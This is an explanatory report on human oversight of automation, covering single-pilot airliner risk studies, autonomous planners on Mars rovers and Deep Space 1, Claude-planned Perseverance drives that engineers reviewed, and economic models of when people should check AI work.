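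NLR also reports that engineers see no reason why airliners could not have something similar, though airline pilots insist on keeping final authority. An airliner rarely flies close to the ground on purpose, so needless interventions should be easier to avoid than in a fighter. But airline pilots seldom black out in turns, and if one does, a second pilot can take over.

### One pilot in the cockpit

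Some manufacturers would like to do without the second pilot for part of the flight. Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in 2017 to examine flights with a single pilot, Forbes BiH reports. Airbus later worked with the airline Cathay Pacific on a plan to introduce long flights by 2025 with only one pilot in the cockpit most of the time.

EASA commissioned a group of researchers led by NLR to study two ways of flying with fewer pilots at the controls. In the first, both pilots fly the take-off and landing, but one sleeps during part of the cruise. In the second, one pilot flies alone from start to finish. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed the cruise version by listing the events a crew might have to handle, from a radio call to a fire, and comparing how two pilots and one would cope with each.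 They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots, and two sets of experiments in Airbus simulators. In the experiments, one pilot was away from the cockpit for up to 150 minutes, while current guidance lets a pilot nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes.

If a lone pilot falls ill, there may be nobody to notice. In an older simulation study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to detect a colleague's subtle incapacitation. The researchers found no instrument that could match a fellow pilot, who can see sweating or closing eyes and ask a question if something seems odd. Software could watch for strange inputs, but a healthy pilot may make no inputs for a long time in cruise. A flight attendant who looked in every 15 minutes might be too late, and cargo flights have no flight attendant.

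Sudden medical incapacitation is very rare, at about 0.45 cases per 10 million flight hours. Milder impairment seems far more common. Pilots in the survey reported noticing it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, which would be one ten-hour flight in 50. That figure relies on pilots' memories and a loose definition of impairment that includes severe tiredness. In one simulator experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the period with one pilot at the controls, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off.

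Waking the other pilot does not immediately restore a crew of two, because people can be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, a state called sleep inertia. The proposed procedure kept woken pilots away from the controls until this had passed, but most pilots in one experiment found that rule hard to follow, especially if the sleeper was the captain and something had gone wrong. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot has roughly 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness in which to wake up, understand what is happening and put on a mask. The evidence is mixed, since crews handled an engine fire just as well after an interrupted rest, although the resting pilot was already up and in the cockpit when the fire began.

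A lone pilot also has nobody to catch mistakes. During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the error only when the second pilot came back. Software can check predictable tasks, such as calculations, but the researchers found no technology that could check every decision. The lone pilot also has to stay strapped in for the whole period, but healthy pilots need the toilet about every two hours.

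Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that one pilot in cruise is as safe as two. That does not establish that flying with one is dangerous. Some of the experiments had few participants, and the researchers could not assess manufacturers' planned monitoring systems because the manufacturers had not disclosed how these would work.

The savings were doubtful as well. Airlines would have to pay for new systems, procedures and training. They could save on wages if the extra rest allowed smaller crews to fly longer routes, but the legal limits on pilots' hours would have to change, and the researchers saw no sign of that.

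### One pilot for the whole flight

A pilot's illness is much harder to survive when no second pilot is resting on board. The companion study, *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), cites American accident data from the 1980s. On scheduled airline flights, 51 pilots became incapacitated, and the other pilot landed safely every time. On charter and other on-demand flights, there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. Those smaller aircraft had far less automation than a modern airliner, so the figures show that a backup is valuable but don't prove that it has to be human.

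An automated backup for a single pilot would have to be able to continue or abandon a take-off, choose an airport, fly there and land if the pilot collapsed. An airline that wants to remove the second pilot therefore needs an aircraft that can fly without any pilot. The remaining pilot would mostly watch, which makes it hard to stay attentive and keep skills up, but would still have to make sudden decisions in an emergency. Some small aircraft can already land themselves if a passenger presses a button, but that is an emergency measure, and regulators accept a lower standard of safety for aircraft that carry few people.

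The study also considered putting the second pilot on the ground. This would save wages only if each ground pilot covered several flights, and it would depend on a secure radio link and on a pilot who might have to handle an emergency after hours of boredom.

EASA has accepted that today's cockpits fall short and wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload, monitors the pilots' alertness and health, and deals with security threats. Airlines would first use this equipment with two pilots on board, and EASA would consider smaller crews only if experience showed that the equipment made flying safer.

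### The dispute in 2026

Supporters of smaller crews argue that little happens during a long cruise, that airlines are short of pilots, and that cockpit crews have been shrinking for 70 years. They also expect savings on salaries and training, which the unions consider the real motive. ALPA's *Two Pilots on Every Flight Deck are Critical* accuses supporters of gambling with safety to cut costs, and cites simulator research by NASA and the FAA in which lone pilots made more errors and used checklists less. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that this research examined "current-day flight operations", so it applies more to removing a pilot from an existing cockpit than to a cockpit designed for one. ALPA has an obvious interest in protecting pilots' jobs, and airlines have an interest in cutting them. The International Transport Workers' Federation has since joined the pilots' "Safety Starts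 with 2" campaign, according to ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*.

Regulators have moved cautiously this year. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that in September EASA was working towards specific requirements for AI in the cockpit. In the same month the FAA said it would end the exemptions that let one pilot fly certain older Cessna Citation business jets designed for two. It had found falsified training records and other widespread breaches of the exemptions' conditions, according to National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026). When flown by one pilot, these jets also had accidents at about twice the rate of similar Citations certified for one. Both groups had a single pilot, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether two pilots are safer than one. It does suggest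 that flying alone is riskier in a cockpit designed for two, though the aircraft may differ in other ways.

Auto GCAS was accepted because it acts when no person can. A second airline pilot usually can act in time, and the main reason to remove that pilot is to save a wage. That was enough to remove the flight engineer, but in 1981 two pilots remained to check each other, and regulators had some 15 years of two-pilot jet flights to examine. Large airliners have no such record with a single pilot, and airlines can't build it until a regulator allows single-pilot flights.

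## Why do spacecraft plan for themselves, and why did this take so long to spread?

An airline pilot can take over from the autopilot within seconds, but a Mars rover's operators can't, because Mars is on average about 225 million kilometres away. A signal takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes to travel one way, depending on the positions of the planets (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*). Operators can also usually send commands at most once a day, because the rover sleeps to save energy and needs an orbiter or an antenna on Earth to be in view.

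Perseverance, which landed in February 2021, is operated by engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Maimone, Verma and colleagues, in *Roving on the Edge*, report that it averages about 93 metres an hour when it steers itself. A signal takes about 25 minutes to make the round trip, according to Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days*. In that time the rover would drive

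93 × 25 ÷ 60 ≈ 39 metres.

If an operator saw a boulder 10 metres ahead in one of the rover's pictures and ordered it to stop, the order would arrive almost 20 minutes after the collision. The rover could instead stop and send a request for help, but the answer might not come until the next day. Trading firms created their own short deadlines by competing with each other, whereas the delay to Mars comes from the speed of light and can't be shortened by hiring more people or buying a better link.

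### What a planner does

An automated planner is a program that works out a schedule from a set of goals, a model of the possible actions and their limits, and the current state of the machine.

Spacecraft have traditionally followed a list of commands with exact times. In *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems*, Freed, Bonasso and colleagues give the example of a command to switch on a thruster at a precise moment, followed by another to switch it off 2.3 seconds later. A planner can accept a goal, such as keeping the camera on a target while it takes pictures, and work out which thrusters to fire. If the spacecraft has already drifted slightly, the planner can correct for that, but the timed commands would point the camera at the wrong place. When conditions differ from those the commands assumed, a traditional spacecraft abandons the list, shuts down most of its activity and waits for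 instructions from Earth.

Here is an invented example. A rover has a working day from 10:00 to 16:00 and 400 watt-hours (Wh) of battery energy to spend. Its operators have given it four goals, with the most important first:

| Goal | Time | Energy | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send data to an orbiter | 30 minutes | 40 Wh | Only at 15:30 |
| Photograph a rock | 1 hour | 60 Wh | Before the drive |
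| Drive to a ridge | 2 hours | 180 Wh, plus heating for the motors | Heating takes 60 Wh for a morning start, 30 Wh from noon |
| Photograph the view from the ridge | 1 hour | 70 Wh | After the drive |

The rover can pursue only one goal at a time, and it sleeps in any gaps. The planner proceeds as follows:

1. It reserves 15:30 for the orbiter.
2. It schedules the rock for 10:00 and the drive for 11:00, the earliest time available.
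3. It tries to add the view from the ridge at 13:00. There is enough time, but the day would now take 40 + 60 + 180 + 60 + 70 = 410 Wh, which is 10 Wh too much.
4. It goes back and moves the drive to noon, when the motors need less heating. The total falls to 380 Wh, and the view fits in at 14:00.

Undoing an earlier choice to make room for a later one, as in the last step, is called backtracking.

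Now suppose the wheels slip, and the drive takes three hours and 270 Wh. The rover reaches the ridge at 15:00 with 400 − 60 − 30 − 270 = 40 Wh left, just enough to send the data, so the planner drops the view from the ridge. With a fixed timetable, the operators would have had to set aside the extra hour and 90 Wh every day, though on most days the rover would not have needed them.

### Driving without a driver

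Perseverance's self-driving system, AutoNav, uses pairs of camera images to map the ground ahead and choose a path. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* describes how AutoNav checks the height of the terrain under each wheel and compares possible routes. Operators can mark areas that the rover must stay inside or avoid.

AutoNav has handled about 90% of the distance Perseverance has driven, compared with about 5% for the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity, according to Gough (2026), in *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*. Maimone and colleagues also say that more than 90% of the driving was autonomous, but their breakdown by driving mode shows that the rover steered around hazards by itself for only 75% of the distance and followed a path sent from Earth for 23%. The higher figure presumably uses a broader definition of autonomous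 driving.

On 19 June 2025 Perseverance drove 411.7 metres, the furthest any rover had driven on Mars in a single Martian day, and steered itself for 403 of them. The drive took about 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). Before Perseverance, the record was Opportunity's 219 metres, set in 2005. People helped set the new record by starting the drive as soon as the rover's motors were warm. They also accounted for the ground's slope so that the rover could drive as late as possible before the Sun shone into its cameras.

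Perseverance matched the total distance driven by Curiosity, an older rover, in about a third of the time. Maimone and colleagues credit both its faster computing, which made more autonomous driving possible, and a mission plan that allows long drives between sampling sites. Verma (2026) reports in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* that Perseverance had driven 45.22 kilometres by 11 October 2026, the most by any vehicle on another world.

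The operators still set the limits, and sometimes loosen them. In late 2024 the rover reached a 75-metre stretch of ground so featureless that it could not measure its own movement by comparing pictures, and it stopped partway through drives on two days. For the next drive, the operators let it continue as long as the measurement worked at least once every 20 metres. They chose that distance because the rover's designers expected that it could free itself even after its wheels had turned through up to 20 metres without moving it forward. The ground was also firm, so the rover was unlikely to get stuck.

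Small errors in the rover's estimate of its position also add up. On one 655-metre drive, the uncertainty grew to almost 33 metres. People on Earth used to correct the estimate by finding the rover on a map made from orbit, which took a full exchange of messages. In February 2026 the rover corrected the estimate itself by matching its own pictures to a map stored on board, so it can drive further before it needs help.

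### Rescheduling the day

Until October 2023, staff on Earth fixed the times of Perseverance's activities in advance. They could not predict exactly how long each activity would take or how warm the motors would be, so they allowed extra time and energy, much of which the rover did not use. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) describes the onboard planner that took over much of this scheduling. Staff still choose the activities, but the planner decides when to run them, when to heat the equipment, and when the rover should sleep.

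The planner draws up a schedule when it starts a new plan and each time the rover wakes. It also reschedules about once an hour while the rover is awake, and whenever an activity fails or ends noticeably earlier or later than expected. If an activity finishes early, the planner can bring the next one forward. If one runs late, it can move later activities back or leave out optional ones. Other activities can use the time and energy that a failed one leaves unused.

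Perseverance's planner does not backtrack, unlike the one in the invented example. It would leave the drive at 11:00 and drop the view from the ridge, even though moving the drive to noon would make room for both. Staff who know the order in which it places activities can allow for this, for instance by telling it not to start the drive before noon.

JPL accepted these weaker schedules to save computing time. If 20 activities each have five possible start times, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, combinations. A backtracking planner would rarely need to try them all, but its running time is hard to predict. Perseverance's main computer is also slow, because its designers chose a processor that could withstand radiation. The rover carries a commercial chip that is more than 20 times as fast, but radiation has damaged that chip's memory. JPL's engineers ruled out backtracking and limited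 each part of the calculation, which let them prove that the planner always finishes.

By 25 September 2025 the planner had handled 656 Martian days and run its scheduling routine 10,688 times, or about 16 times a day. Operators can add optional activities, which run only if there is enough energy left. Chien reports an informal analysis of more than 300 days in which 96% of these activities succeeded, adding about 7.7% to the rover's work. No fault had forced the team to go back to scheduling activities at fixed times. Chien's team built the planner, but two years of daily use on an expensive mission is good evidence that its operators trust it.

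### Remote Agent flies Deep Space 1

NASA had tested a more ambitious planner 24 years earlier. In May 1999 a program called Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, a probe launched to try out 12 new technologies. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, describe its main parts:

- **The planner** turned the mission's goals into a schedule, using a model of what the spacecraft could do.
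- **The executive** broke each activity into commands, sent them, and checked whether they had worked.
- **The fault diagnosis program**, Livingstone, compared the spacecraft's readings with a model of how it should behave, inferred what had gone wrong, and recommended a repair.

If the executive could not carry out or repair a plan, it tried to put the spacecraft in a safe state and requested a new plan from the planner.

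The team had prepared a 12-hour trial followed by a six-day one. In March 1999 the managers of Deep Space 1 ruled out switching off the camera, because they worried about the effect on temperatures, and restricted the use of the engine. The team compressed the longer trial into two days. With less spare time between activities, the planner had to backtrack more, and in tests it sometimes ran out of time before finding a schedule. The team redesigned the trial to avoid the worst cases, which reduced the failures to about 0.5% of possible start times. The short trial was then cancelled because a separate fault on the spacecraft had used up some of the available time.

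Remote Agent took over on the morning of 17 May. The team simulated a camera switch stuck on, and the planner produced a new schedule that allowed for it. The next morning, Remote Agent failed to turn off the engine when it should have. Two parts of the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other, which programmers call a deadlock. This could happen only if the two parts ran in an unlucky order, and it had never happened in about 3,000 runs on the ground, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999). The spacecraft was in no apparent danger, and the team ended the trial after 29 hours, with about 70% of its objectives met.

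Engineers quickly wrote a fix, but the project's managers refused to send it because there was too little time to test it and it might have introduced unknown faults. They considered the old fault unlikely to recur during a new six-hour trial, so they let the unrepaired program fly one on 21 May. Remote Agent completed the objectives that day by handling three more simulated failures. It restarted an electronics unit, recognised that a sensor had failed rather than the device it was measuring, and switched to other thrusters when one stuck.

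The deadlock exposed a weakness in the testing, but better methods might have caught it. Freed and colleagues report that model checking, which systematically explores the possible orders of a program's events, had already found several similar errors in another part of Remote Agent. A later study concluded that better tools for model checking would very likely have found the deadlock before the flight.

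### Why mission managers held back

After Deep Space 1, researchers expected this kind of autonomy to become common soon, but more than a decade later it was still not standard practice, as Frost (2011) writes in *Challenges and Opportunities for Autonomous Systems in Space*. Even the best-known successes had come with tight restrictions. According to Freed and colleagues, NASA meant Remote Agent to control Deep Space 1 for the whole mission, then reduced this to partial control during two weeks when little was at stake. A later system, the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, was allowed onto the Earth Observing 1 satellite only after its main mission had ended. In 2004 the system detected unusual heat from Mount Erebus, a volcano in Antarctica, and scheduled another observation by itself.

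Managers were cautious partly because such software was hard to test. A spacecraft may fly only once, with nobody on board to take over if the software fails, while airliner automation goes through many test flights and has pilots as a backup. An autonomous planner can also respond to the same goal in many different ways, so there are far more cases to test than with a fixed list of commands. The Remote Agent team found and fixed more than 800 bugs in six months using fast, simplified simulators, but it could run only 10 tests in four weeks on one of the most realistic test systems.

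Managers also wanted software that had already flown successfully, which Frost calls "flight heritage". But a new system can get that record only if some manager agrees to fly it without one. Researchers often wrote their programs to demonstrate new ideas, not to meet the standards for flight software, and a program built for one mission had no flight record. NASA's New Millennium Program, which included Deep Space 1, existed partly to solve this problem by flying new technologies as experiments. Frost complained that by 2011 there was no long-term strategy to continue that work for autonomy.

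The incentives favoured caution as well. Frost describes NASA as so risk-averse that failure embarrassed it even on missions where it had accepted more risk to save money. The cost of writing and testing the software was easy to see, but the benefits of fewer operators or more science were uncertain. Some people outside the field also associated autonomous spacecraft with the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

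Frost calls concerns about reliability, complexity and cost "perceived requirements", because not all of them reflect what a mission needs. Frost and Freed worked on autonomy at NASA and wanted it adopted, so they may underrate the managers' case. Managers had good grounds to worry about unexpected behaviour, since Remote Agent's planner had sometimes run out of time in tests and its executive failed in flight.

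Missions could also usually manage without an onboard planner. Landing on Mars takes about seven minutes, too short for help from Earth, so engineers have always automated it. On the surface, distance made real-time control impossible, but managers could still plan each day in advance. A rover can follow timed commands, stop when something is wrong and wait for the next day. This wastes time, but the mission can still succeed.

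Freed and colleagues recommended that managers extend autonomy in small steps. Software might first adjust the timing of activities, then their order, then the methods it uses, and only later the goals. They had seen trust grow this way at NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a control program ran an experimental water-recycling system. Engineers first insisted that someone stay overnight to watch it, but after three months they let it run unattended.

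Perseverance's planner took a similar route. JPL began developing it in 2016 and started its main test campaign in October 2021, when the rover was already on Mars, so engineers could base their tests on hundreds of plans the rover had carried out. They ran three short trials on Mars in 2023, and more than 150 staff completed training before the planner entered regular use that October. The planner has less freedom than Remote Agent was meant to have, but NASA uses it every day.

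### Planning where people can be reached

A planner on Earth can save people work while leaving the final decision to them. During the Gulf War of 1991, the US military planned the transport of troops and equipment with a program called DART, which could produce in hours plans that had previously taken weeks. Military staff could change the assumptions, inspect the result and decide whether to use it. They were close enough to the computer to do this in time, and they had good reason to, since a bad plan could have sent ships and aircraft to the wrong places. For Spirit and Opportunity, NASA similarly used a descendant of Remote Agent's planner on Earth, where staff edited each day's plan before sending it.

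The first drives on Mars planned by an AI model followed the same pattern. On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes chosen by Anthropic's language model Claude. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that the model used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulders and sand ripples. It then chose waypoints, the intermediate positions along the rover's route. Human planners normally do this work and usually place waypoints no more than 100 metres apart.

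Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how JPL's engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, including its predicted position and possible hazards. They also reviewed the route themselves and made minor changes. Ground-level pictures, which Claude had not seen, showed sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the engineers divided that part of the route more finely. During the drive, AutoNav could still steer the rover around obstacles between waypoints.

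Claude therefore had less autonomy than AutoNav, which steers without anyone approving each turn. In these drives Claude worked as a tool AI, proposing a route that people could change or reject. It was used mainly to save staff time. Anthropic, which develops Claude, says that JPL's engineers expect it to halve the time spent on route planning, but this is an estimate, not a measured result. In October 2026 Verma described the team as still exploring generative AI for this purpose.

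A rover loses little driving time when a person stays in charge of its route. The team usually sends commands only once a day, so the rover can set off just as early if the engineers finish their checks before the next transmission.

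## When does it pay to stop checking each step?

People can check the next plan between transmissions to Mars without delaying it, but few jobs have such a gap. A program that needs approval at every step has to wait for a person to check it, and that person has to be paid. Economists and computer scientists have recently built models of when these checks are worth the delay and expense. The models mostly concern cost, one of the possible reasons for autonomy given earlier. They all depend on the verification cost, which is the time, money and skill needed to find out whether the system's work is right.

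### How a person limits the speed of the work

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. The same arithmetic, now called Amdahl's law, applies to work that people share with software. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a job takes, and software makes everything else s times as fast, then

speed-up of the whole job = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

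However large s becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/h.

Suppose a report takes ten hours, two of which are a manager's review, so h is 0.2. Software that does the other eight hours' work ten times as fast cuts the total to 2.8 hours, a speed-up of 3.6. Software that is 100 times as fast cuts it to about 2.1 hours, a speed-up of 4.8. The limit, with instant software, is 5. But if the manager halves the review to one hour, the job takes about 1.1 hours with the 100-times-faster software, a speed-up of more than 9. The faster the software gets, the more a firm gains by cutting the manager's time instead of speeding up the software further.

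The person's share includes any time the work spends waiting for them. A ten-minute review that sits in an inbox for four hours adds more than four hours to the job.

Amdahl's law describes one job from start to finish, so it can overstate the loss to a firm with many jobs. The manager can review one report while the software writes the next. But at two hours per review, the manager can approve only four reports in an eight-hour day. The law also leaves out the value of the review, which may prevent a mistake that would waste far more than two hours.

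### One check for several steps

A firm can reduce the person's share and still keep some review by having the person check less often. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) analyses "AI chains", in which AI does several consecutive steps and a person checks only the last output. In the paper's example, a data scientist defines a question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. If AI does the middle three steps as a chain, the data scientist reads the draft report but doesn't check the data or the analysis separately.

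Let v be the time the person spends on each attempt, to request the work and check the result. The AI gets the first step right with probability q₁, the second with probability q₂, and so on. It has to get every step right in the same run, or the person rejects the result and the AI starts the chain again. On average, the person therefore spends

v ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

An extra step makes failure more likely, but it adds nothing to v, because the person still checks only the last output.

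As a result, it can make sense to give the AI a step that a person does better. Suppose an analyst can clean a set of figures by hand in 8 minutes, while getting the AI to do it would take the analyst 10 minutes per attempt. If this were the only step, the analyst should do it. But the next step is a chart, which the AI draws, and that also takes the analyst 10 minutes per attempt. The AI succeeds at each step 90% of the time.

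- If the analyst cleans the figures and the AI draws the chart, the analyst spends 8 + 10 ÷ 0.9 = 19.1 minutes.
- If the AI does both and the analyst checks only the chart, the analyst spends 10 ÷ (0.9 × 0.9) = 12.3 minutes.

The chain would still be slightly quicker if the AI cleaned the figures correctly only 60% of the time. Most economic models of automation assign each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. That rule fails here because the cost of a step depends on who does the steps just before and after it.

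The order of the work therefore matters as well as its content. In one example from Demirer and colleagues, a person needs 5 units of time to do any step by hand and 1 unit to manage the AI, which always succeeds at easy steps but only a tenth of the time at hard ones. If a job has ten steps that alternate between easy and hard, the person does best to give the AI the five easy steps, check each one, and do the hard ones by hand, which takes 30 units. If the five easy steps come first, one check covers them all, and the total falls to 26. Demirer and colleagues give the example of a lecturer, who can hand over research, examples and slides as one block of preparation, while a tutor does similar things in between exchanges with a student.

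Chains can also make firms reorganise suddenly. Another of the paper's examples has two steps. The short step needs an expensive specialist and is hard for AI. The long step needs only a cheaper worker and is easy for AI. AI quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the chance that AI completes a step of standard difficulty.

| AI quality | Cheapest arrangement | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | People do both steps | 18 |
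| 0.25 to 0.77 | The specialist does the first step, and the cheaper worker checks the AI on the second | Falls from 18 to about 12.5 |
| Above 0.77 | AI does both, and the cheaper worker checks the end | Falls from about 12.5 to 2 |

An improvement from 0.64 to 0.77 saves the firm about half a unit. The next improvement of the same size, to 0.90, saves more than 8, because the firm no longer needs the specialist. A firm might therefore see little benefit from better AI for years and then abruptly remove a person. But the last row assumes that the cheaper worker can tell when the specialist's step has gone wrong, and in many jobs the firm was paying the specialist for that ability.

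### How reliable must each step be?

A simplified version shows how good the AI has to be. A job has n steps, the AI gets each one right with probability q, and every check takes v minutes. If a person checks each step, the AI needs 1/q attempts per step on average, so

time to check every step = nv ÷ q

If the person checks only the end, all n steps have to succeed in one run, so

time to check only the end = v ÷ qⁿ

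The two are equal when

q = n^(−1/(n−1))

which is about 0.63 for 4 steps and 0.77 for 10. Above that success rate, a single check at the end takes less of the person's time. With ten steps and ten-minute checks, the average times in minutes are:

| Success rate per step | Check every step | Check after every fifth step | Check only the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 143 | 119 | 354 |
| 80% | 125 | 61 | 93 |
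| 90% | 111 | 34 | 29 |
| 95% | 105 | 26 | 17 |

When each step succeeds 80% of the time, the person does better to check twice than once or ten times. The best length for a chain is roughly 1 ÷ ln(1/q) steps, where q is the success rate per step. That is four or five steps at 80% and about 20 at 95%. A chain of that length succeeds only about 37% of the time, and the person would throw away the results of the rest.

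Such waste makes sense only if the AI's runs are free and instant, as the formulas assume. Suppose instead that each step the AI attempts counts as two minutes of the person's time. At a success rate of 80%, checking only the end then takes the equivalent of 279 minutes, compared with 150 for checking every step. The formulas also assume that attempts succeed or fail independently, but an AI that has misunderstood the instructions may fail the same way however many times it tries.

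The most doubtful assumption is that the final check takes no longer than any other. Demirer and colleagues assume that reading a report takes the same effort whether or not the AI also fetched the data behind it. But a report can read perfectly well and still use the wrong exchange rate, and the reader would have to go back to the data to find out. The single check at the end saves time only if it takes less than

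n × qⁿ⁻¹

times as long as an ordinary check. For ten steps, that is 6.3 times as long at a success rate of 95%, but only 1.3 times at 80%. If each extra step adds half an ordinary check to the final one, the final check takes 55 minutes, and the AI needs a success rate of about 94% per step instead of 77%. If the final check takes as long as ten separate checks, the chain saves nothing at all.

People also miss errors. If an AI gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, about 40% of its runs contain a mistake. If a final check misses one faulty run in ten, about 6% of the accepted results are wrong, close to the 5% that would be wrong if each step were checked with the same miss rate. If faults are harder to see at the end and the final check misses half of them, a quarter of the accepted results are wrong. Checking only at the end therefore suits work whose final output exposes earlier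 mistakes, such as a program that crashes if any part of it is faulty.

### Do people use AI in chains?

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions with O\*NET, a US government database of about 18,000 tasks across more than 850 occupations. They took ratings of which tasks suit AI from earlier research, and data on where people actually used AI from Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude. Those records gave usable labels for 2,347 tasks, and the researchers counted the rest as manual. O\*NET doesn't list tasks in the order people do them, so the researchers used a small GPT model to put each occupation's tasks in a plausible order.

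**AI tasks should be next to each other.** They were, more often than chance would predict. Runs of consecutive AI tasks averaged 1.45 tasks, which is short but clearly longer than in 1,000 versions of the data with the tasks in random order and another 1,000 with the AI labels assigned at random.

**Occupations should use AI less when the tasks suited to it are scattered.** The researchers scored each occupation on how scattered these tasks were, with a maximum score of 1. Among occupations with the same share of suitable tasks, the share of tasks done by AI was 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in the score. This result holds when suitable tasks include those where AI needs extra software, but the researchers found no clear effect with a narrower definition.

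**A task should be more likely to go to AI if the tasks next to it do.** To test this, the researchers compared similar tasks in different occupations. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if the one immediately before or after it was an AI task. The difference shrank to 4 or 5 points when they compared only tasks of the same detailed type. Tasks two places away made no difference in that comparison.

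The researchers say that these relationships may not be causal. A language model put the tasks in order, although ten differently worded prompts gave similar results, and the records cover only Claude. More importantly, the data show where people used AI but not whether they checked each result. Two neighbouring tasks done with Claude count as a chain of two even if the user carefully read both results. When the researchers looked only at tasks that Anthropic classed as automated, the effect of neighbours was smaller and often not statistically significant. The tests support the idea that AI use spreads to adjacent tasks, but they provide little evidence that it spreads because people can skip checks.

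### When the worker decides whether to check

The calculations so far assume that whoever saves time by skipping a check also bears the damage from any mistakes. But in most firms, a worker does the checking and the employer bears much of the damage. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, study what happens when the worker's interests differ from the employer's.

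In their model, a worker decides whether to do a task by hand or delegate it to AI, and how much effort to spend on checking the AI's work. More effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns. When the worker catches an error, they redo the task by hand. The chance that a delegated task ends in success is therefore

AI's success rate + (AI's failure rate × share of errors caught × worker's success rate)

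In the paper's illustrative setting, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A success is worth 8 units to the worker and 14 to the employer, and a failure costs them 6 and 12. The employer also bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. Take a worker of middling speed, for whom doing the task by hand costs 2.5 units of effort. By hand, the worker gets

0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5 = 2.0

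and by passing on the AI's output unchecked, the worker gets

0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1

The same calculation for the employer gives 6.75 and 4.9. Whether the worker checks depends on their skill at finding errors, rated in the example from 0 to 1. At a skill of 0.1, a unit of effort spent on checking returns at most 0.56 units of benefit, so the worker is better off not checking. At 0.5, both the worker and the employer gain from checking.

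| What the worker does | Success rate | Value to the worker | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task by hand | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Delegates without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and checks, with an ability of 0.5 | 76% | 3.6 | 7.3 |

The weak checker in this example is neither lazy nor overconfident. Unchecked delegation saves the worker 2.5 units of effort, which more than makes up for the worker's share of the extra failures. The employer loses because it suffers more from each failure and gains less from the saved effort. For this worker, AI benefits the employer only if the worker's checking ability is above about 0.37. (Psychological lapses in checking would make matters worse, but the model doesn't need them.)

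Small differences between workers can produce large differences in behaviour. If delegating one task out of ten benefits a worker, delegating all ten benefits them ten times as much, so the worker delegates everything or nothing. When the two options are almost equally good, a slight change can switch the worker from one to the other.

A faster worker might need only 1 unit of effort to do the task by hand. With a checking ability of 0.35, this worker does everything by hand. At 0.36, the worker gives everything to the AI and puts about three-quarters of the maximum effort into checking its work. This small improvement in checking ability lowers the success rate from 75% to just over 74%, and the value to the employer from 7.2 to about 7.05.

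A better AI can leave an employer worse off. Suppose a worker who is weak at checking AI output can do a task by hand with 1.25 units of effort, and so doesn't use an AI that succeeds 65% of the time. If the AI's success rate rises to 67%, the worker delegates the task to it without checking. The success rate on the task then falls from 75% to 67%, and the value to the employer falls from 7.1 to 5.4.

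The change from unchecked to checked delegation is more gradual in this example, because the effort a worker puts into checking rises from zero once their ability passes the point where checking is worthwhile. Even the jump between manual work and delegation depends on assuming that the tenth delegated task is worth as much as the first. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises faster as workers delegate more, some workers delegate only part of their work and the change becomes smoother, but employers are still harmed.

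If employers can observe checking, they can respond by paying for it directly. With a reward of 0.2 units per unit of effort, the middling worker would start to check at an ability of about 0.14 instead of 0.18. This is a modest improvement, and the worker with an ability of 0.1 still wouldn't check.

Huang and colleagues show how to fit the model to real data with a set of X-ray diagnoses, but they don't present this as a test of the model. Working alone, one clinician agreed with a panel of experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 of 38 cases, and the AI did so in 14. With the AI's help, the clinician did so in 15 and took about a third less time than alone. This fits the risk the model describes, that the worker saves effort while the results get worse. But a difference of two cases for one clinician could easily be due to chance.

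### How many actions should someone review?

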